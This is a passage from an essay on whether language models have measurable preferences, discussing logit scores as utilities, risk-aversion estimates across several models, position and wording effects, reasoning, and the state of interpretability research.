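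Steering is a closer equivalent of stimulation. A researcher adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activity while it reads a question, without retraining it. In our earlier example, a horse, a kayak and a parrot had utilities of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, and the model chose the horse over the kayak 73% of the time. Suppose a researcher uses the probe's weights to raise the kayak's value by 0.6. The model should then choose the kayak over the horse half the time, and over the parrot 88% of the time, up from 73%.

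It wouldn't be enough for the model to choose the kayak more often, since a pattern that made it mention kayaks or answer "A" more often could have the same effect. The effect should have the predicted size for several alternatives and stay the same when the researcher swaps the order of the options. The prize experiments give us reason to doubt that the model would also work harder for a kayak, but if it did, we would have much better evidence that the pattern represents a preference and not just an opinion.

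### Scores as utilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, look for utilities in the last step before a model answers. To pick its next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, known as a logit. It then draws a token at random, with the probabilities

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ / τ),

where uᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and τ is a setting called temperature. If "A" scores 5, "B" scores 4 and other tokens score so low that we can ignore them, the model answers "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5.

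The economist Daniel McFadden had used the same formula for people in the 1970s. In his logit model, a person chooses the option with the highest value of uᵢ + τεᵢ, where uᵢ is the steady part of the option's utility and εᵢ is a random disturbance with a particular distribution. Economists can't observe uᵢ in people, so they estimate it from choices. Buchanan and Foster show that the two formulas are identical when a language model has to answer with a single token, so researchers can read uᵢ directly from the model.

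They asked twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns and levels of risk, and described the models' choices with the utility function

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, which measures risk, and a larger β means more aversion to risk. For the seven models with public weights, they estimated β from the scores. For the other five, they mostly estimated it from repeated choices.

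All twelve models were risk-averse, with values of β from about 0.003 to 0.011. This difference is large enough to reverse the ranking of two investments, one that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10 and another that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30. If β is 0.003, their utilities are about 5.6 and 7, so the second is better. If β is 0.011, they are about 4.5 and −1, so the first is better.

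The models always favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. Eleven of the models rarely showed preference cycles, but Claude 4.5 Haiku failed about 14% of the transitivity tests.

### Irrelevant features

The same scores also depended on the options' labels and positions, which shouldn't matter to an investor. When both options were the same investment, most models strongly favoured one label. Among the seven models with public weights, position never decided the choice when one investment was clearly better. But it decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of choices between investments that were equally good according to the fitted function.

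Adding a third investment that was worse than the other two also changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. In McFadden's model, these odds should stay the same because they depend only on the utilities of the two investments. Gemma 4's average result corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds, and the average result for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 corresponds to a change of about 17%. By contrast, some orbitofrontal neurons respond to a juice in the same way whatever the alternative is.

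The estimates of risk aversion could also depend on how the researchers described the investments:

| Model | β in the original wording | β in a compact format | β in a reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Gemma 4 has a fairly stable attitude to risk across these questions. Either Llama 3.1 became almost indifferent to risk when the researchers removed a few words, or β describes only how it answers one version of the question.

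Buchanan and Foster also trained copies of Llama 3.1 to have particular attitudes to risk. With target values for β of 0.0001 and 0.0045, they recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456 from investment choices that weren't in the training. These estimates are close to the targets but differ from them by several standard errors. The training also nearly eliminated the preference for one label over another when the investments were identical. But it made the more risk-averse copy more sensitive than the original model to a worse third option.

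This result shows that the method can recover a utility function when one exists, and that the trained pattern extends to new investments. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because training adjusted the model until the difference between its scores for "A" and "B" matched the difference in utility, and the method then read those same scores. The result doesn't show how the model works out the scores, or whether it would be equally cautious if it had to manage a budget.

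### A bridge principle or a new label

The scores appear at first to meet all three conditions. They fit the model's choices, the model uses them to choose between options, and adding 1 to the score for "A" multiplies the odds of "A" by about 2.7 at a temperature of 1. They seem to provide a realisation principle, which identifies the inner states that function as utility.

But McFadden's formula fits any model that picks tokens this way, whether its scores reflect preferences or knowledge. It fits just as well when a model answers whether Paris or Rome is the capital of France.

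A language model's token scores are close to the rewards in Rawat and Rust's recipe for fitting any behaviour, which sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. At a temperature of 1, a token's score is the logarithm of its probability plus the same constant for every token. So "the model chose A because A had more utility" only redescribes the choice if "utility" just means the score for that one question.

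The claim gains content when the scores from many questions must fit one function of return and risk. Buchanan and Foster note that the scores within one question are always transitive, so only comparisons between separate questions can reveal a cycle. Their evidence for preferences therefore comes from the consistency of the scores across questions, not from the identity with McFadden's model. The identity is still useful because it lets researchers measure a model's leanings precisely without asking the same question hundreds of times.

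Giving a value to a letter also differs from giving one to an investment, because "A" stands for a different investment in each question and its score depends on what "B" is. But an offer value cell responds to grape juice itself. To find something similar in a language model, researchers would have to look for a quantity that the model attaches to an investment before it turns the comparison into a letter.

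### Answers that follow reasoning

The identity covers only answers that a model gives immediately. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability that it ends up choosing A is

P(A) = Σ P(r) × P(A given r),

where the sum runs over every piece of reasoning r that it might write. Suppose 70% of these favour A and 30% favour B, and the model always follows its reasoning. Just before the answer, the score for the favoured letter will be far above the other. No single set of scores will reveal the 70%, because that depends on choices the model made much earlier, perhaps when it first mentioned the danger of losing money. Researchers could still estimate the 70% by repeating the question, but they would be back to inferring utilities from choices.

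Buchanan and Foster let four of the models reason before answering. The estimated β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for Llama 3.1 and rose from 0.0031 to 0.0039 for Qwen 3 (8B). Position bias grew in three models and reversed in the fourth. A preference measured from immediate answers may therefore not survive reasoning. They present that preference as the model's default, which matters when someone asks for an answer without any explanation. But many AI systems now reason at length before acting, so their immediate answers may be a poor guide to what they will do.

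### Using the training reward as the link

Language models have one advantage over monkeys here because developers know what they rewarded during training. A reward is defined independently of the choices we want to explain, so it could link utility to something outside the theory. For example, saying that a model chose the safer investment because it values safety isn't circular if we know it values safety because developers rewarded safety.

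A record of the rewards used in training doesn't show what the learner came to value. A music teacher may give Maria a sticker for each piece she plays without mistakes. Maria may come to care about accuracy, stickers, or pleasing her teacher, or she may just acquire careful habits. The teacher's record of the stickers doesn't show which of these happened. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing the reward models that developers use in training with a language model's own values. The training procedure uses the reward to adjust the model, but the model doesn't have to use the reward when choosing.

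Several goals may also earn the same reward in training, as with the mouse whose cheese was always on the left. Buchanan and Foster reduced this problem by training and testing on a wide range of investments, but they used only one kind of question.

The reward is more useful as a guide to what to look for. Researchers could take the copy of Llama 3.1 with a β of 0.0045 and search its earlier layers for quantities that track return and risk. They could then alter the one that tracks risk and check whether the model's choices change as the utility function implies, including in a task where it manages money over several steps. If the choices do change that way, the reward would explain where the preference came from, and the altered quantity would show how the preference produces choices.

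### What researchers can currently see

It is uncertain whether anyone can do this for the most capable models. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms completely by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's researchers now concentrate on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are progressing better. Anthropic uses them to monitor its models, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

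Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. This makes it riskier to explain a model's choices by its written reasons, and more important to examine its internals.

Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons in modern models are much easier to understand than most people had thought. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on his essay, calls this an important advance but disputes that researchers will soon fully understand these models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether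 the methods work on models whose designs are secret. The same essay says that one purpose of such research is to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations.

If Cammarata is right, candidates for utilities should become easier to find. A neuron that responds to risky investments might be one. But researchers would still have to show that the model compares the neuron's activity across options, and that changing this activity makes the model more or less cautious.
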